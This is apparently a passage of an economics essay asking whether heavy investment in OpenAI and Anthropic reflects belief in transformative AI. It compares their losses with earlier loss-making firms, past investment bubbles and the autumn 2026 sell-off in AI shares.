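On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, Amodei explained why he limits spending on computing even though he thinks powerful AI, which he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could arrive within one to three years. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of roughly $10 billion. If that growth continued, the rate would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But Amodei said that a company that bought computing in expectation of $1 trillion of revenue would go bankrupt if the growth came just a year late.

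At the example's ratio of costs to income, the computing needed for $1 trillion of revenue would cost $600 billion a year. If revenue were $100 billion that year, the developer would be short by $500 billion, more than the large funding rounds of 2025 and 2026 raised combined. The developer would fail, even though the customers might well arrive a year later.

Amodei can expect powerful AI soon and still be cautious about how much he commits to spend, because he doesn't know how long customers will take to adopt it. Companies have to test a new system, reorganise work around it and satisfy their lawyers, and even a very capable model can't speed up all of that.

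EconoTimes reported that in December 2025 he went further and said Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile. That is well below the 40th percentile in the example. For such a small order to be right in the example, an idle block would have to hurt the developer as much as a loss of 360, six times what the block cost. That could be true if idle computers might bankrupt the company.

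He may instead have meant that Anthropic should be able to pay its bills even if growth is that slow. In that case, a company with savings can order much more than it would need if growth were slow. In the example, four blocks cost 240, so if customers want only one, the developer takes in 100 and needs another 140 to survive. With 140 in the bank, it can safely order for the 40th percentile. This may be why Anthropic raised so much more in November, though it had spent so little of its investors' money.

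Expecting transformative AI can even make a developer more cautious, because it has more to lose by going bankrupt before the transformation. The hypothetical company described earlier is worth $1.11 trillion to someone who sees a 5% chance of transformation, and $0.49 trillion to someone who sees none. An extra order might bring in $40 billion of profit on average but raise the chance of bankruptcy by five percentage points. That added risk would cost the believer about $55 billion, making the order a mistake, but would cost the sceptic only about $25 billion, making the order worthwhile.

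The opposite argument is that computing may decide which company builds transformative AI first. Someone who expects transformative AI and accepts this argument should order more computing despite the risk of bankruptcy. Sam Altman's view that too little computing is the bigger threat to OpenAI is consistent with this. The leaders of both companies talk about transformative AI, so the difference in how much computing they want probably depends more on how they weigh bankruptcy against falling behind than on how soon they expect transformative AI.

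Developers also can't always buy as much computing capacity as they want, because chips and electricity are scarce and suppliers may refuse to build for a customer whose current sales couldn't cover the cost. Anthropic has admitted that it underestimated its needs, and expensive short-term rentals left it with a small operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Ordering too much, on the scale Amodei described, would have ruined the company.

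## Comparison with earlier loss-making companies and investment booms

Amazon, Tesla, WeWork and Uber all lost large sums while they grew, and investors kept funding them without expecting any of them to change the economy's growth rate. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses look similar, ordinary venture finance is enough to explain why investors tolerate them.

### Six companies in their loss-making years

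The table shows each company in the year of its largest operating loss, with two exceptions. WeWork is shown in 2018, its last full year before its failed attempt to go public, although it lost more in later years. OpenAI will lose more in 2026, but that year isn't over. The older companies' figures come from their annual reports and prospectuses. Losses are in 2025 dollars, but the sums raised are not adjusted for inflation.

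| Company and year | Operating loss | Share of revenue | Revenue growth | Loss per extra dollar of revenue | Raised before first profitable year | Years from founding to first yearly operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2000 | $1.6 billion | 31% | 68% | $0.77 | about $2.4 billion | 8 |
| Tesla, 2017 | $2.1 billion | 14% | 68% | $0.34 | about $13 billion | 17 |
| WeWork, 2018 | $2.2 billion | 93% | 106% | $1.81 | over $10 billion | None before bankruptcy in year 13 |
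| Uber, 2019 | $10.8 billion | 61% | 26% | $2.99 | about $23 billion | 14 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | 160% | 253% | $2.23 | about $190 billion so far | None in 11 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | over $8 billion | about 160% | about 1,100% | about $1.70 | $126.8 billion before its IPO | None in 5, but one profitable quarter |

The totals raised are rough. Those for Amazon and Tesla include bonds and convertible notes, while Uber's includes only shares. OpenAI's total adds Microsoft's $13 billion to the later rounds and includes $35 billion that Amazon has promised conditionally. Anthropic's total comes from PitchBook.

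*Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports Anthropic's operating loss and twelvefold revenue growth. The loss fits the filing's other figures, since *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that a $34 billion accounting charge made up most of the company's $42 billion net loss that year. The share of revenue is an estimate. Anthropic spent about $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, and even in the last quarter its revenue was less than 70 cents for each dollar of that spending, so its revenue for the year was probably no more than about $5 billion.

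OpenAI's loss stands out in absolute size. Landes calculates that it was fifteen times Amazon's largest yearly loss, but the calculation compares OpenAI's operating loss with Amazon's net loss and ignores inflation. Adjusted for inflation, OpenAI's operating loss was thirteen times Amazon's. As a share of US GDP, which has grown since 2000, it was about eight times Amazon's. Anthropic's loss was smaller than Uber's in 2019, although more than half of Uber's loss was $4.6 billion in stock-based pay, most of which came due because of its IPO.

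Both AI companies also lost more relative to revenue than any of the others, though younger companies have had similar ratios. Tesla lost $147 million on revenue of $117 million in 2010, or $1.26 for every dollar of sales. OpenAI is unusual in that it was still losing more than a dollar per dollar of sales when its revenue was over a hundred times Tesla's in 2010.

The AI companies' losses look much more ordinary when compared with their revenue growth. OpenAI lost $2.23 for each dollar it added to its yearly revenue, and Anthropic lost about $1.70. WeWork lost $1.81, and Uber lost $2.99, or about $1.40 if Uber's pay in shares is excluded.

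Anthropic's finances have also improved faster than the older companies' did. Its operating loss fell from about 160% of revenue in 2025 to 4% in the first nine months of 2026. Uber took four years to go from its worst year to an annual operating profit, and Amazon took two.

WeWork is the most useful comparison for judging investors' motives. It leased offices, divided them up and sublet them. Investors didn't need to expect a transformed economy to back it, yet they funded losses almost as large as its revenue. They valued it at $47 billion in January 2019 and at about $8 billion that October. Ordinary venture investors can therefore fund very large losses for years, including at companies they have overvalued.

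These companies are not a fair sample, because they are the ones that became famous. Webvan, an online grocer, also built expensive warehouses ahead of demand and went bankrupt in 2001. Amazon's success is weak evidence of the odds facing a company that loses money today.

The sums raised have less precedent. Even without Amazon's conditional money, OpenAI has raised more than five times as much as Uber did in constant dollars. Uber's early funding could come from venture funds and a few large outside investments. OpenAI also needed money from suppliers, state funds and SoftBank, so more of its investors have motives other than a venture return.

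### What the losses paid for

Amazon expanded its warehouse space from about 300,000 square feet to more than 5 million in 1999. This was far more than it needed at first, but the space was still available when sales caught up. Uber spent heavily on discounts for passengers and bonuses for drivers. This spending created no physical assets, but Uber could stop it at once. Uber was losing about $1 billion a year in China when it sold its business there to a local rival, Didi, in 2016. The sale ended those losses and gave Uber a stake in Didi.

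OpenAI's largest expense in 2025 was research and development, which cost $19.2 billion, according to Landes. That was 56% of all spending and more than the company's revenue. A trained model lasts longer than a discount, since it works for as long as anyone runs it, but it doesn't hold its value like a warehouse, since customers leave it for better models. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 after four months.

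Suppose a retailer spends $10 billion on warehouses that last twenty years, and an AI developer spends $10 billion on a model that it will replace after one year. Ignoring interest, the retailer needs $500 million a year of gross profit to recover its money, while the developer needs $10 billion in a single year. If sales arrive two years late, the retailer still has eighteen years to earn the money back, but few people will want to pay for the developer's model because it is out of date.

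So an investor can't assume that OpenAI will become profitable as Amazon did, by increasing sales from what it has already built. A developer also can't stop spending as easily as Uber left China, because it would lose its lead in its main market. Some research and customers carry over from one model to the next, but investors in a frontier developer are relying on its ability to keep producing good models, so their position is closer to that of a drug company's shareholders than a retailer's.

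### How plentiful money changes what investors fund

Investors pay more for the same company when they have more money to invest. Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *Money chasing deals?*, examined more than 4,000 investments in young companies between 1987 and 1995. Doubling the money promised to venture funds raised the companies' valuations by 7% to 20%, according to Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021) in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*.

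Such research is difficult because good opportunities both attract money and raise prices. Gompers and Lerner therefore looked at changes in the supply of money that had little to do with the opportunities. For example, many pension funds try to keep a fixed share of their assets in venture capital. When the stock market rises, their venture holdings fall below that share, so they commit more money to venture funds even if start-ups' prospects haven't improved.

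New commitments to American venture funds rose from $7.6 billion in 1994 to $101 billion in 2000, according to Financial History (2023). That is nearly four doublings. If the effect of each doubling had stayed the same, the added money alone would have raised valuations by 30% to 100%.

Private funding for AI companies was $211 billion in 2025, according to Crunchbase data cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, and is on course to triple in 2026. By the same rule, this would raise valuations by roughly a tenth to a third. The rule may not hold for rounds this large, where venture funds supply only a small part of the money. But even an effect several times larger would explain little of the rise in Anthropic's valuation from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. Most of that rise must be due to the company's growth and investors' hopes for it.

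Plentiful money also changes which companies get funded. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2004. They compared start-ups funded in quarters when many others were raising money with those funded in quieter quarters.

| | Funded in busy quarters | Funded in quiet quarters |
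|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Reached an IPO | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at IPO, before new money | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the first three years, among those that reached an IPO | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups funded in busy quarters failed more often, but the successes were larger and more inventive. After they adjusted for industry, period and other differences, moving from a fairly quiet quarter to a fairly busy one raised a start-up's chance of failure from 20% to 35% and added $54 million to the value of start-ups that went public. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this pattern, because it should also have made the successes weaker.

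The same investors behaved differently at different times, so the pattern wasn't due only to inexperienced investors rushing in. To check that the money itself mattered, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the sums raised one to two years earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds tend to give money to buyout and venture funds together, but the amount buyout funds raise shouldn't depend on how inventive new start-ups are. The effects were larger with this method.

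One explanation is that a risky company needs several more funding rounds before it can support itself, and in a boom its first investors can expect other investors to pay for them. Few companies depend on later rounds as much as a frontier developer does, so plentiful money could have made investors much more willing to fund OpenAI even if their beliefs about AI had stayed the same.

The average first round in the sample was only $5.5 million, so these results apply best to new laboratories and the earliest rounds at OpenAI and Anthropic. In AI, causation may also run in the other direction, since excitement about the technology is a large part of why money became plentiful. But investors back more ambitious companies of other kinds during booms too, so their backing of unusually ambitious AI companies in a boom doesn't show that they have come to believe in transformative AI.

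### Right about the technology, wrong about the shares

Investors in a boom can judge a technology correctly and still lose money. *Short-Term America Revisited?* (Gompers and Lerner, 2003) describes the boom in computer disk drives. Sales rose from $27 million in 1978 to $1.3 billion in 1983, and venture investors backed nineteen manufacturers, mostly in 1982 and 1983. Between October 1983 and December 1984, the average listed disk-drive company lost 68% of its value. Investors seem to have valued each company as if it had no competitors.

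Suppose a new industry has five companies and will earn $10 billion a year in total. If investors price each company as though it will earn 40% of that total, they are paying for $20 billion of annual profit. As a group, they will have paid twice what the shares are worth, even if every investor forecast the industry's size correctly.

British investors made a similar mistake with railways in the 1840s. Passenger numbers roughly doubled between 1845 and 1850, but railway shares fell by about two-thirds from their 1845 peak. Rival companies had built lines to the same towns, construction cost more than they had planned, and many of the later lines ran through places with little traffic.

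Railway building took up about 7% of Britain's national income at its height in 1847. By comparison, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $496.7 billion on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If they continue at the third quarter's pace, they will spend about $700 billion for the year, or roughly 2% of US GDP. Some of that is for data centres that have little to do with AI.

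Most railway shareholders wanted a good dividend. The best lines had paid about 10% a year when government bonds paid around 3%. Railways later transformed the economy, but shareholders didn't need to expect that to buy shares. A country can therefore spend a larger share of its income on a new technology than America now spends on AI, even if investors have no unusual beliefs about the future. High spending shows that investors expect strong demand, but it is poor evidence that they expect anything more.

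Investors in the telecom boom of the late 1990s correctly expected internet traffic to grow quickly, but they overestimated the rate. Traffic was roughly doubling every year, while telecom executives repeated a claim that it doubled every hundred days. Over two years, doubling every year multiplies traffic by four, while doubling every hundred days multiplies it by more than 150. Engineers also learned to send far more data through each fibre, so the cables already in the ground could carry most of the growth.

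Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, was worth nearly $50 billion at its peak and went bankrupt in January 2002. A buyer later paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised company. The cables kept working, and internet companies and their users benefited from cheap capacity that the original shareholders had paid for.

AI developers face some of the same dangers because several are building for the same customers and the amount of computing needed for a given task keeps falling. Unlike the telecom companies, which had cables lying unused, Anthropic was so short of computing in 2026 that it paid high prices to rent more. But a shortage today doesn't rule out a surplus in 2029, when much of the capacity now on order will be running. An AI surplus would also leave less behind than a railway surplus, because chips become outdated within a few years while railway lines last for generations.

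Janeway and colleagues describe research by Goldfarb and Kirsch on 58 technologies over 150 years, only some of which led to speculative bubbles. Bubbles required uncertainty about how the technology would make money, inexperienced investors who could buy the shares, and a story that many people believed. AI already had the uncertainty and the story, but ordinary savers had few ways to buy shares in a frontier developer until 2026, when SpaceX and Anthropic listed.

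### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, which allows a rough test of investors' motives. If AI funding follows the usual cycle, private investors should become less generous when the stock market falls. Robinson, a finance scholar, found that venture funds' cash flows and returns follow the market considerably more closely than buyout funds' do. Investors who firmly expect transformative AI within a few years should react less, because a fall in share prices hardly changes what a company that builds it would eventually be worth.

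The sell-off began in August, according to *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026). On 5 November, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4% after midterm voters backed limits on data centres. The Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (CNA, 2026) reported that investors feared governments might force pauses in construction.

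On 20 November the Nasdaq fell another 5.28% and lost the last of its gains for the year, according to Digital Journal's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). By 1 December the S&P 500 was in a correction too, Faridi (2026) reported in *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction*.

The two developers' valuations fell with the market. According to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI secures $11 billion as valuation falls below target*, OpenAI wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion for its autumn round and settled for $1.25 trillion, 17% less. Expectations for Anthropic's IPO dropped from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, or 25%. The Nasdaq was then about 12% below its October record. Shares in young, fast-growing companies usually move more than the market in both directions, so an ordinary funding cycle would produce falls of about this size.

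Even allowing for purchases by index funds, investors had clearly not lost interest in frontier AI. Anthropic raised $93 billion in its IPO in the middle of the sell-off, and by 1 December its shares were well above the IPO price while the rest of the market was weak. On 25 November, for example, Anthropic's shares rose 1% while Nvidia's fell 3.8% and Oracle's fell 5%.

Figures for private funding as a whole don't yet cover the worst weeks. AIAIAI.FYI gives $242 billion for the first quarter, about $143.5 billion for the second and $102 billion for the third. This decline, which began long before the sell-off, reflects a few giant rounds by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, listed earlier. Without them, the totals are about $70 billion, $79 billion and $102 billion, so funding for everyone else was rising until at least September. The site calculates its running total for the fourth quarter by assuming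 that the third quarter's pace continued, so that total can't show whether investors pulled back.

Even complete figures would be weak evidence of what investors believe, because those who expect transformative AI can also have good reasons to pay less. The hypothetical developer with a 5% chance of transforming the economy is worth $1.11 trillion to an investor who requires 15% a year. If market anxiety leads the same investor to require 17%, the value falls to $0.94 trillion, even though nobody's beliefs about AI have changed. That 16% drop is almost the same as OpenAI's. Investors who had borrowed against other AI shares may also have had less to invest, however strongly they believed in transformative AI.

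The causes of the fall weaken the test. Limits on data centres would delay transformative AI as well as ordinary sales, so both kinds of investor should have lowered their valuations of the companies. Nvidia's shares fell from about $174 to as low as $125 while its chief executive was temporarily out of the job, and rose 30% on the day he returned. Those movements had little to do with either explanation. OpenAI's sales were also disappointing at the time. A fall that started outside AI, such as one caused by a banking crisis, would better distinguish the two kinds of investor.

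AI shares could even fall because the technology succeeds. In a 2009 model by Pastor and Veronesi, summarised by Janeway and colleagues, investors can spread the risk of a new technology across other holdings while few companies use it. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, they can't, so they demand a higher return and share prices drop. Faridi points out that the American market now closely follows a small group of AI companies, which is the situation the model describes.

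Private funding can also take much longer than one autumn to respond. Gompers and Lerner found that after the stock market crash of October 1987, the flow of money into venture funds kept rising until the end of 1989, because institutions had already promised the money and could change course only slowly. After the internet crash of 2000, by contrast, venture investment fell by more than half within about a year. Continued AI funding through the winter would therefore be consistent with an ordinary investment cycle in which funding hasn't yet started to fall.

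Another test will come when Anthropic's early investors become free to sell. Janeway and colleagues cite research linking the timing of the internet crash to the end of similar waiting periods. Venture funds paid their backers less than $4 billion in the third quarter of 1999 and more than $20 billion in the first quarter of 2000, just before the Nasdaq peaked. Funds near the end of their ten-year lives have to sell regardless of what their managers believe, so sales by investors with no deadline, such as state funds and rich individuals, will be more informative. If these investors expect Anthropic to transform the economy, they have little reason to sell at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.
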